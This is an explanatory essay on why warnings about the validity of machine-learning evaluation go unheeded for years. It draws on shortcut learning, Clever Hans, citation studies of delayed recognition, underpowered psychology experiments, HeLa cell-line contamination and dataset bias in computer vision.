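# Why warnings about machine learning validity go unheeded for years

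## Delayed recognition in science and shortcuts in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To build software that tells cows from horses, an engineer collects labelled photographs and lets an algorithm adjust a model, which is a large mathematical function, until its outputs match the labels. Since the late 1980s, the field has mostly evaluated models by scoring them on examples that were not used to build them.

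Since at least the early 2000s, researchers have also warned that these scores can mislead. A model can pass a test for the wrong reason, and a test can measure something other than what its name suggests. Some warnings changed practice quickly, and some overstated the problem. Others proved right, but researchers cited them for years without changing their own practice. Explaining this last pattern requires knowing how the tests work and fail, and what sociologists of science have learned about findings that scientists accepted late.

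### Training, test sets and scores

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a random split of the available data. Researchers use one part, the training set, to choose a rule, and hold back the other, the test set, to see how the rule does on new examples. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, meaning that the same process generated and selected all the examples. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A model that does well on the training set and badly on the test set has overfitted, which roughly means that it has memorised the training examples.

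A benchmark turns this procedure into a public contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its parts as a learning problem, a dataset with a fixed split, a metric and a leaderboard. On MNIST, a benchmark of small grey images of handwritten digits, the problem is to name the digit and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard MNIST as solved. The format spread because of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had for decades funded research that promised machine translation and machine vision but had no good way to measure progress.

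A model f's score on n test examples with inputs xᵢ and correct labels yᵢ is its empirical error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the size of each mistake. People want to know the expected error, which is the average mistake over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. By the law of large numbers, the empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test examples are independent of the model (nobody trained it on them), are i.i.d. draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. This guarantee doesn't cover examples from other sources, such as a photograph from a different country or a patient from a different hospital.

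### Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

A horse called Hans is the standard example of passing a test for the wrong reason. Wilhelm von Osten, a schoolmaster in Berlin, exhibited the stallion, who answered questions by tapping a hoof and appeared to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes. In September 1904 a commission of experts looked for trickery and found none.

*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1907; English translation 1911), describes the experiments that settled whether von Osten's horse could work out answers himself. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When shown cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials with a knowing questioner and in 8% of 49 trials without one. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another,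 so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men shared their numbers. Pfungst also tested Hans in large blinders. The horse answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not.

The clue was a movement of the questioner's head. Questioners unknowingly bent forward very slightly after asking, which started Hans's tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Hans had learned a real skill, and it worked nearly every time in an ordinary exhibition because the questioner nearly always knew the answer.

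Pfungst's account of the controls that failed is at least as useful as his result. An earlier pair of blinders, which von Osten had altered, was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peeped round the edge. Von Osten counted those doubtful trials as trials without sight. By that count Hans answered about half the questions correctly while "blind", and newspapers reported that he did not need to see his questioner. In a test of the calendar Hans got 4 dates out of 14 right, and it turned out that his keeper had been present and happened to know those four. This resembles what machine learning researchers call leakage, in which information that would be missing in real use enters training or model selection and inflates the score. People had tested Hans before Pfungst, sometimes with negative results, but they had not alternated the two kinds of trial, so an enthusiast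 could always attribute a failure to the horse's fatigue.

Geirhos and colleagues call the modern version of the fault "shortcuts", which they define as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

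At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also pass an i.i.d. test, because the test pictures share every regularity of the training pictures, including the accidental ones. An ordinary test set can therefore reveal overfitting but not shortcuts. Detecting a shortcut requires out-of-distribution data, examples that differ from the training data in some systematic way, such as a cow on a beach for a model that has only seen cows on grass. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much, because Geirhos and colleagues find that accidental regularities persist in very large datasets.

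Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what somebody intended, and the intention is often hard to write down. Nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also note that the problem had long been known under other names: covariate shift, anti-causal learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Because it had so many names, a warning in one part of the field could easily fail to reach people with the same problem in another.

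### Validity

Von Osten's exhibitions had a problem with what psychologists and educational testers call validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Validity depends on the conclusion as much as on the test. A score of 98% on the number cards is good evidence that Hans will tap correctly when the questioner is in view and knows the number, but it is no evidence that Hans can read.

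Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this idea to benchmarks. In their account, a measurement implies an inference when combined with certain assumptions. A researcher should state the inference, list the conditions under which it would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, a large photograph-labelling benchmark, the modest inference is that a model will do about as well on more photographs of the same sort. Concluding that it will do well on other collections of photographs takes further assumptions, and concluding that the field is making progress on image classification in general takes still more. The three conditions for a sound estimate of the expected error support only the modest inference.

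A validity warning is a published argument or demonstration that a common way of testing does not support the conclusions people draw from it. It is an unusual kind of discovery because it offers no new ability and lowers the value of published results, sometimes including the author's own. One would expect researchers to accept it less readily than a new method that raises scores.

### Why scientists accept some findings late

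The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in *Science* in 1961 that scientists, and not only churches and governments, resist discoveries. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) attributes the resistance in his examples to a few causes: the new idea goes against fashionable science, it crosses the boundary of a specialism, or its author has too little standing to be heard. A later study by Stephen Cole, which the paper also cites, found that a paper's reception depends mostly on its quality, but that the author's reputation also has an influence.

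Gunther Stent's 1972 article *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* attributes delayed recognition to the state of knowledge at the time rather than to the character of scientists. His example is Oswald Avery, who showed with two colleagues in 1944 that DNA is the hereditary material in bacteria. Geneticists discussed the finding widely and, by Stent's account, did not distrust it, but for eight years they could do very little with it. In a 1950 symposium volume on the first half-century of genetics, only one of the 20 essayists gave Avery more than a passing mention, and that essayist doubted whether the active substance was pure DNA.

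The obstacle was chemical, because most chemists had thought DNA was a monotonous repetition of the same four units, and a molecule that is always the same cannot carry information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that DNA's composition varies from species to species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of the DNA goes in and most of the protein stays out. Opinion changed within months. From this case, Stent defined a discovery as premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications with generally accepted knowledge.

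Stent thought that a premature finding could be false and that scientists could reasonably leave it alone. He described experiments of the 1960s in which psychologists claimed to transfer a memory from one animal to another by injecting tissue extract. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check, and the effect may never have existed. He also quoted the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose theory of how gases stick to solids met ridicule from about 1916 and came back into favour only in the 1950s. Polanyi nevertheless defended his critics. He argued that science needs a prevailing view and a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts it, since most such evidence turns out to be mistaken. Anyone who criticises a field for ignoring a warning has to answer that argument.

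Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, accepted that scientists neglect or resist premature discoveries, and gave a wider range of reasons than Stent had, including obscure authors, obscure journals and barriers between disciplines. They also described the opposite case, the postmature discovery, which makes people ask why nobody made it sooner. The methods already existed, and scientists of the time could have understood the result and why it mattered.

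Zuckerman and Lederberg took their example from Joshua Lederberg's own work. In 1946 he and Edward Tatum observed genetic recombination, a form of sex, in bacteria. The experiment had in principle been feasible by 1908, but nobody tried it successfully because everyone took it for granted that bacteria only divide. Even the group's name, Schizomycetes, means "fission fungi". Medical bacteriologists were interested in disease, and geneticists in larger organisms. Reports of variation in bacteria were so widely blamed on contamination that careful researchers avoided the subject. Lederberg was a medical student with no thesis at stake, and Tatum had other projects, so both could risk a failure. Zuckerman and Lederberg concluded that well-established and marginal scientists take on risky problems, while those in between have too much to lose.

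Stent described the symptom well: a whole field knows about a result, talks about it, and does not act on it. But of these ideas, his seems at first sight to fit machine learning worst. Every textbook teaches that a test score holds only for data from the same source, and any graduate student can get from there to "this model may be relying on the background." Many of the checks are also easy to run. One can hide the image from a model that answers questions about images and see whether its score drops, which is more or less what Pfungst did with his blinders. If nobody runs a check like that for ten years, it looks postmature.

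### Measuring late recognition

Sociologists had argued from individual cases, which are easy to find. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, wanted a rule that a computer could apply. In *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* (1990), he looked for papers with ten or fewer citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age twenty. About 20 of the 750 most cited papers in his index qualified. One was Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors for adrenaline, which averaged 8 citations a year for a decade and reached 134 in 1967. Ahlquist blamed the delay on entrenched opinion, because his idea did not fit what pharmacologists had believed since 1890.

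In 2004 the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan gave such papers the name that stuck, sleeping beauties. His definition, like Garfield's, depended on cut-offs that he had to choose. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, got rid of the cut-offs with a single number, the beauty coefficient B. Write cₜ for the citations a paper receives t years after publication, tₘ for the year in which its citations peak, and cₘ for the number in that year. Then

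B = Σ [ (cₘ − c₀) · t / tₘ + c₀ − cₜ ] / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = tₘ.

The first part of the bracket, (cₘ − c₀) · t / tₘ + c₀, is a straight line from the citations in the year of publication up to the peak. Subtracting cₜ gives how far the paper falls below that line in year t. The division shrinks this shortfall in years when the paper already had several citations.

A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10 has B = 90. The line rises by 2 a year, so the shortfalls in years 0 to 9 are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. Each is divided by 1, and they add up to 90. The shortfall in year 10 is 0 because the paper is on the line. If the paper had received 2 citations in each of years 0 to 9, B would be 40.5. A paper whose citations rise steadily by 2 a year is always on the line, so its B is 0. B is also 0 for a paper whose citations peak in the year it appears.

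Ke and colleagues computed B for 22 million papers. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 article on adsorption in solutions has the highest value, 11,600, and its citations took off in 2002. The top 15 also includes Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis and the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned quantum mechanics, so even famous authors' papers can be recognized late. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest B, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, and researchers outside the field were often the ones who revived interest in the work.

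Citation studies have found delayed recognition to be rare. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, searched 450,000 papers from 1980 for those with few citations in the first five years and many in the next fifteen. They found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000, and concluded that nearly all significant research gets its citations within three to five years. Later studies with other cut-offs also found low rates. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found that, of 989,205 physics papers that had gone five years without a citation, 52 averaged at least five a year over the next two. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance of delayed recognition at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no early citations.

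Ke and colleagues disagreed, and called the phenomenon "not exceptional", because B varies continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from the rest. Chance doesn't explain the extreme scores. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping the order in time, no paper scored above 30, whereas some real papers exceed 1,000.

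The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Glänzel and Garfield counted the papers that passed a strict threshold and found few. Ke and colleagues showed that any such threshold is arbitrary, but their measure, B, doesn't remove the problem. As *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes, a user who wants a list of sleeping beauties must still choose a cutoff. The top 1% of Ke and colleagues' 22 million papers begins at a B of 33.21, which would include the invented paper with ten empty years and one decent one. Long, dramatic delays are rare, and mild ones are hard to separate from a paper's normal citation history. In 2004, Garfield signed an article calling delayed recognition a myth. By Mir and Ausloos's count, his own 1980 essay introducing the term had received only ten citations from other people by then.

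### From citation to routine use

However common late citation is, it is the wrong measure of whether researchers heed warnings about validity. Suppose a paper shows that models can pass a popular benchmark by using a shortcut, and it gets 30 citations in its first year, 60 in its second and 90 in its third. Its beauty coefficient, B, is zero, which means that by this measure the field recognised it without delay. Yet every one of those citations may appear in an article's limitations section, after ten pages of results on the same benchmark. A warning can also change practice without being cited. If a journal makes a check compulsory, thousands of researchers may comply without citing whoever first asked for it.

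Avery's discovery shows that scientists can know about a result without using it, and Garfield found a smaller example in microscopy. In 1951 Thomas Anderson published a way of drying specimens that kept their three-dimensional shape. He recalled that "everyone knew about it" from the pictures he showed at meetings. Microscopists adopted it only in the late 1960s, when the scanning electron microscope became practical and gave them a reason to use it.

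Uptake, the response to a warning, happens in stages. First, other researchers cite the warning. Later, some of them run the test it calls for. Finally, the test becomes routine, or a journal, conference or regulator requires it. The lag is the time from the first clear warning to a given stage, so the same warning can have a lag of months to its first citation and decades to a requirement. A claim that a field "ignored" a warning is nearly meaningless unless we know which stage it refers to.

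The same questions apply to any warning. When did somebody first state it clearly, and when did the most convincing demonstration appear? These dates may be far apart, and if practice changed soon after the better evidence arrived, Polanyi's defence applies, because researchers were waiting for proof, perhaps reasonably. When did the test first become routine anywhere, and what prompted that? The cause could have been a new tool, a public embarrassment, a rule or a generation of newcomers, and anyone who wants the next warning to be heeded sooner would need to know which it was.

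The last question is whether the warning was right. People tend to remember the warnings that proved correct, and looking only at those would make everyone who doubted a warning seem obstinate. Some warnings resemble the memory-transfer experiments, which most neurophysiologists were right to leave alone. Others concern a real fault but exaggerate its size. Judging a warning requires a long record, and the longest records come from psychology, where researchers used samples too small for the effects they sought, and from biology, where researchers worked for years on the wrong cells.

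## Low statistical power and contaminated cell lines

### Experiments too small for their effects

In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a survey of one year's articles in the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. He wanted to know the power of their experiments, which is the probability that an experiment gives a statistically significant result when the effect under study is real. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

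Suppose a course really raises IQ by 7.5 points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the effect is half a standard deviation, which Cohen called medium. A psychologist gives the course to 30 people and compares them with 30 others. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 15 × √(2/30), or about 3.9 points, and the difference must be about twice that, 7.75 points, to be significant. Since the true difference is only 7.5, the experiment finds a significant difference slightly less than half the time, and its power is about 0.48. When it does find one, it almost always exaggerates the benefit, because only differences above 7.75 points are significant. With 64 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 5.2 points and the power rises to 0.80, the level Cohen recommended.

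The average power for medium effects in Cohen's survey was 0.48, which Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, compared to a coin toss. Replication Index's *Studies in Psychology are Underpowered and We Know it Since Cohen (1962)* (2025) gives the averages for small and large effects as 0.18 and 0.83. The seriousness of the warning therefore depended on how large psychological effects really are. If most were large, the experiments were nearly adequate. Cohen wrote that the average effect observed in later surveys was about medium. Those surveys drew on effects that researchers had measured, often in small experiments, so the true average may well be lower.

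Cohen at first blamed the neglect of power on a scarce and difficult literature. In 1969 he published a handbook that required only an introductory statistics course, and references to it rose from 4 in 1971 to 214 in 1987. In *Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989) surveyed the successor to the journal Cohen had studied to see whether researchers had acted on his warning. Median power for a medium effect had fallen from 0.46 in 1960 to 0.37 in 1984, because researchers now used stricter thresholds when they ran several tests at once, without adding participants to compensate. Only 2 of 64 experiments mentioned power, and none estimated it. Some researchers took a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed, although median power in those cases was 0.25.

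Power looked slightly higher in other journals. Rossi (1990), in *Statistical Power of Psychological Research*, calculated power for 6,155 tests published in three journals in 1982 and got 0.17, 0.57 and 0.83 for small, medium and large effects.

In 1992 Cohen wrote that it was "not at all clear" why researchers still ignored statistical power, since methodologists all agreed with him, about a dozen computer programs could calculate it, and popular textbooks covered it. He found it even stranger that editors and reviewers went along with this. Polanyi's defence of scientists who wait for better evidence doesn't apply here, because nobody was disputing the evidence.

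### A simulation of competing laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, proposed that researchers neglected power because they benefited from doing so. They combined 25 older reviews of power with 19 newer ones, covering articles from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, and the year explained about 0.1% of the variation. The reviews cover different journals and fields, and Smaldino and McElreath looked for the newer ones only among papers that cited Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer. The results therefore don't track one population consistently over time, but they would probably have shown a large improvement if there had been one.

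Power this low also raises the share of positive results that are false. If psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true, a power of 0.80 yields 80 true discoveries. At the 5% threshold, the 900 false hypotheses yield 45 false positives, so 36% of the positive results are wrong. With a power of 0.24, there are only 24 true discoveries and still 45 false positives, so 65% of the positive results are wrong.

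Their simulation has 100 laboratories, none of which cheats. Each has a power W, the probability of confirming a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100, which stands for everything a careful researcher does to avoid fooling herself. The two together fix the lab's false-positive rate:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Every lab starts with power W = 0.8 and effort e = 75, which makes the false positive rate α equal to 0.05. More careful studies take longer, so in each round a lab begins a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. This probability is about 0.63 for the starting labs and 1 for a lab with the minimum effort.

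Smaldino and McElreath simulated competing labs for a million rounds, 50 times for each setting. A lab that begins a study usually picks a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. If the result is positive, the lab publishes it and earns one point. If it is negative, the lab can't publish it. At the end of each round, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most points founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with an occasional small random change.

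When they let power change and held effort fixed, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so the labs "confirmed" every hypothesis they tested. No real field would tolerate that. In a more plausible version, they held power at 0.8, as a strict journal might, and let effort change. Effort fell and false discoveries increased, because the program rewards labs only for the number of findings they publish, and labs that make less effort publish more. According to the formulas, a starting lab publishes a new finding about once every 13 rounds, and 36% of its findings are false. A lab with minimum effort publishes nearly nine times as often, and 88% of its findings are false.

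Replication did not stop effort from declining in Smaldino and McElreath's simulated labs. Labs could repeat published studies for half a point, with publication guaranteed, and a lab lost 100 points whenever another lab failed to reproduce its finding. Effort fell more slowly when half of all studies had to be replications, but it still reached the minimum. In a simpler version without inheritance, careful labs could score higher on average once replication was common. But the top scorers were careless labs that had, by luck, avoided a failed replication, and in the full model it is the top scorers that start new labs.

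Smaldino and McElreath think the result holds if negative results are harder to publish or if carelessness speeds up output, and both seem true of most sciences. They did not test the full range of settings, and they treat all publications of new findings as equal. The model also doesn't fully match the survey that precedes it, because "power" in the model covers a lab's whole way of working, including flexible analysis that turns up effects in small samples. It can therefore be high where statistical power is low. Sample size fits better under "effort". The model shows that honest people competing on publication counts are enough to keep bad methods going, but it can't show that this happened in psychology, let alone in machine learning.

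### What changed in psychology

From about 2012, psychologists reported repeated failures to reproduce well-known findings. Unlike Cohen's calculation, which was about experiments in general, each failed replication concerned a particular result that people had been teaching. Reformers called for larger samples and for preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data.

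Sample sizes in psychology did grow. *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time* covers 3,176 studies in six journals and reports a median of 40 participants in 1995, 56.5 in 2006 and 122.5 in 2019. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) used about 240,000 articles from 2004 to 2024 to measure the share of significant results that had only just passed the 5% threshold. Such results replicate less often, and their share fell in every branch of psychology. Bogdan adds, in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, that the median sample in social psychology rose from 80–100 to about 250, while samples in the cognitive, developmental and clinical branches, where each participant costs more, grew by 50 to 100%.

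Top journals used to publish slightly weaker results than others and now publish stronger ones. Smaldino and McElreath had asked for this kind of change in rewards, although Bogdan finds that robust work still does not bring matching career success.

Practice began to improve fifty years after Cohen's survey, but it still has some way to go. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* (Vankelecom, Schacht and colleagues, 2025) found a power analysis in 9.5% of articles from 2015–2016 and in 30% of those from 2020–2021. Some of these analyses are probably a formality. *A Multi-faceted Mess*, a review of 443 power analyses from 2016 and 2017, found that researchers rarely based the calculation on the smallest effect that would matter. Even 250 participants is not a large sample. Split into two groups, it is plenty for a medium effect, but it gives only about one chance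 in three of detecting a small one, which requires 393 people in each group according to Cohen's tables.

### HeLa cells under other names

Biologists had a simpler problem. Many of them were studying the wrong cells. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so researchers can use it for decades and send samples to colleagues. George Gey and his colleagues established the first human cell line, HeLa, in 1951 from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a patient at Johns Hopkins Hospital. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that if a few get into another culture, for instance through a shared pipette, they can completely replace the original cells, even though the flask still carries the original label.

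In 1966 the geneticist Stanley Gartler announced that HeLa cells had contaminated 18 supposedly separate human cell lines. He published the finding in *Nature* as *Apparent HeLa Cell Contamination of Human Heteroploid Cell Lines* (1968). Part of his evidence was an enzyme that comes in several forms. All 18 lines had type A, which, according to the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), occurs only in African Americans, and in about 30% of them. Henrietta Lacks, the source of the HeLa cells, was African American. Even if all 18 donors had been too, the chance that all of them carried type A would have been less than one in a billion.

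Walter Nelson-Rees made the case for contamination much harder to dismiss. He helped run a cell bank in Oakland, California, that the National Cancer Institute paid to check and distribute cell lines. He identified HeLa by the striped patterns its chromosomes show when stained. The University of California's memorial *Walter Anthony Nelson-Rees* credits his team with showing that at least 40 common lines, including supposed breast and prostate cancers, were HeLa, and with finding about 240 other mix-ups. He published the names in *Science*. Some colleagues took it well and warned the laboratories that had received their cells and the journals that had received their papers. Others kept using the cells. An editorial in *Nature* called him a "self-appointed vigilante", and he reported receiving an anonymous telegram that offered him a one-way ticket to South Africa. He retired in 1981, and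 the Society for In Vitro Biology gave him a lifetime award in 2004.

It was reasonable to argue about how common HeLa contamination was. *Absence of HeLa cell contamination in 169 cell lines* (1977) reported that 169 of 192 tumour lines had the other form of the enzyme and so could not be HeLa. Anyone who had concluded from Gartler's work that most human lines were HeLa was wrong. Of the other 23 lines, 3 came from Black donors. But even if only some of the remaining 20 were HeLa, a researcher had good reason to check a line before basing a career on it. Later surveys of other collections support this concern. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (Weiskirchen, 2026) cites one from 1999 in which 45 of 252 human tumour lines were not what their suppliers believed.

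### Counting the affected papers

In *The ghosts of HeLa*, Horbach and Halffman (2017) estimated how much of the literature is based on misidentified cell lines. They started from a public register of such lines and took the 451 for which no genuine stock is known to exist. For 255 of these, they found the article that first described the line and collected every article citing it. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451. Some names, such as "WISH" and "OF", matched unrelated articles, so they tightened 26 search terms and dropped 15. Together, the two searches found 32,755 articles, which other papers had cited about half a million times.

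Horbach and Halffman read random samples and found that 6.5% of the articles did not belong. The search probably missed more articles than it wrongly included, because most authors name their cells only in the methods section, which it could not reach. The total of 32,755 includes articles published before anyone knew the cell line was false, so it measures the damage rather than how often researchers ignored warnings. These articles make up a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells. Although 57% of them date from 2000 or later, research on cells has grown too, so a rising count doesn't establish that this share has risen.

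Their case studies are better evidence of whether researchers heed warnings. In 2001 researchers showed that a prostate cancer line called ALVA-31 was actually PC-3, another prostate line. Of 22 later articles that cited ALVA-31, 20 used the cells and 2 mentioned the mistake. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 to check that the result did not depend on the type of cell, but the repeat could not show this because the two lines were the same. Another line, JCA-1, came from a bladder cancer, not a prostate cancer, and only 3 of 18 later articles showed any awareness of this. Gartler himself had pointed out that the origin of the cells is sometimes irrelevant, for example when an experiment can use any human cell, but it does matter when a paper's title says "prostate cancer cells".

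### Cheap tests and compulsory ones

Since 2001 biologists have had a standard DNA test, short tandem repeat profiling. It counts how often certain short sequences repeat at several places in the genome, which distinguishes one donor from another, much as in forensic work. According to Weiskirchen, the test now costs less than €40 and takes half a day. Yet Horbach and Halffman saw no fall in the yearly number of affected articles after 2001. As with Cohen's tables, making the check easy was not enough to make people do it.

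In 2007 the biologist Roland Nardone proposed that journals and funders should refuse work on untested cells. The editors of the *International Journal of Cancer* tried to organise a common rule, but the journals and funders they approached declined, saying that checking was the responsibility of authors and reviewers. The journal introduced its own rule in 2010. Other publishers, including *Nature* and Cell Press, followed with looser rules, and the US National Institutes of Health now asks grant applicants about authentication. Reporting is still patchy. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* ranked journals by the share of their 2019 cell-line papers that stated a check for identity or contamination, and *eLife* ranked first, at 71%.

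*Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the strict rule. Between July 2018 and June 2021 the journal considered 747 manuscripts using 4,138 human cell lines. About 65% arrived without valid test documents, although the rule was at least eight years old. At least 5.2% of the lines were false, and HeLa was the contaminant in 44% of those cases. Such a rule evidently protects the journal that adopts it more than it protects the literature. The editors followed 63 manuscripts they had rejected with an explanation of the problem. Other journals published 50 of them, 45 with the false data still in place, and in 5 cases the authors had simply renamed the cells.

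Cell line contamination has become less common, at least where people take care over their cells. A German cell bank tested 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines received between 1990 and 2014. Contamination fell from 15% to 6% among lines that came from their originators or from certified banks, but stayed between 14% and 18% among those passed on by other laboratories. Ralston and Haskayne (2026), in *Cell line authentication: a commercial service provider perspective*, report that 4.7% of the established human lines their laboratory tested in 2024 were misidentified, and 2.4% in 2025. None of these was on the register of known false lines, so the mix-ups had probably happened recently, in the customers' own laboratories. Two years are too few to show a trend, and customers who send their cells for testing may be more careful than most.

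## Object recognition: datasets that did not represent the world

The best-known warning in computer vision rests on a story that is probably untrue, rather than on a calculation like Cohen's or an enzyme test like Gartler's. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network classified every photograph correctly, including those the researchers had held back for testing, but did no better than chance on a new batch. Someone eventually noticed that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

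The writer Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, traces printed versions of the story back to 1992 and finds no original source. The versions disagree about the decade, the army, and whether the tanks were photographed under clouds or in sun. There was, however, a real project in 1962 and 1963, when Laveen Kanal and colleagues at the company Philco-Ford built a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that he had heard a talk on such a system about fifty years earlier, and had suggested there that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have found out whether he was right. Gwern infers that people repeated his suggestion until it was told as fact. If Fredkin heard about Kanal's project, his objection may not have applied,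 because a 1962 report from the team describes a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, nevertheless lists the tanks as Incident 29, and includes Gwern's essay among the reports on it.

Whether or not the tank story is true, it suggests an easy test, which is to photograph more tanks on another day. Knowing the story does not seem to make people run the test. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who knew the story, hired students to photograph 54 kinds of insect for an identification project. The students photographed one kind at a time, and the alcohol around the specimens formed different bubbles on different days. The resulting classifier performed surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that influenced its answers showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich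 was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book".

### Caltech 101 and its backgrounds

By 2006, published evidence showed the same fault in widely used benchmarks. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg et al., 2006) examined Caltech 101, a collection of pictures in 101 categories that had become the standard test. Its objects mostly sit in the middle of the frame, at a uniform size and in a stock pose, with little behind them. Antonio Torralba, a co-author, averaged all the pictures in each category pixel by pixel. Varied photographs would have blended into a nearly uniform field, but people could still recognise many of the Caltech averages.

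Accuracy on Caltech 101 had risen from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006. Ponce and colleagues doubted that this showed much about object recognition. The three best methods scored nearly the same, although they modelled objects in totally different ways. The 17% in 2004 was also barely better than the 16% from a baseline that only compared small greyscale versions of the pictures.

A newer competition, PASCAL, had two test sets in 2005. The organisers drew the first from the same sources as the training pictures, and assembled the second from Google's image search and new photographs. Every method entered did worse on the second. To find out why, some of the group trained and tested a classifier on only the background, outside the object's outline. This is a blind baseline, a model that isn't given the evidence the task is supposed to require. The background was often enough to identify the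 object in the first test set, but it helped much less in the second, and was almost useless for bicycles.

The same experiments also gave some reassurance. A classifier given both object and background did no better than one given only the object, so the objects carried most of the information. Shuffling the backgrounds during training also made the classifier more robust. In 2006, Ponce and colleagues recommended larger and more varied datasets as a remedy and called them a priority for the field. They mentioned comparing results across different datasets, which would test for the problem, only in half a sentence at the very end, where they said it would be "extremely useful".

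### "Name That Dataset"

Five years later, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) measured the problem in twelve well-known datasets, most of which were supposed to be as varied as possible. If the datasets were fair samples of the visible world, it should be very hard to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros trained a standard classifier of the time on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. It identified the source of new pictures correctly 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

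Some of this was unsurprising, since one dataset had more city streets and another more countryside. So they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. Caltech's cars mostly appeared from the side, and many of ImageNet's were racing cars.

Recognising a dataset does no harm by itself, so the second experiment measured how well a classifier trained on one dataset worked on others. It used six datasets that all had labelled cars and people. For each one, Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, and tested it on all six. They scored it by average precision. The classifier ranks the test pictures by how likely they are to contain a car, and gets 100 if all the pictures with cars come first. A random ranking would get about 5 here, because 50 of the 1,050 test pictures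 had cars. They did the same for people, and for detection, in which the program must find the object within the picture.

| Task | Average precision on the home dataset | Average precision on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying cars | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| Detecting cars | 72.4 | 44.8 |
| Classifying people | 43.7 | 23.4 |
| Detecting people | 71.1 | 45.6 |

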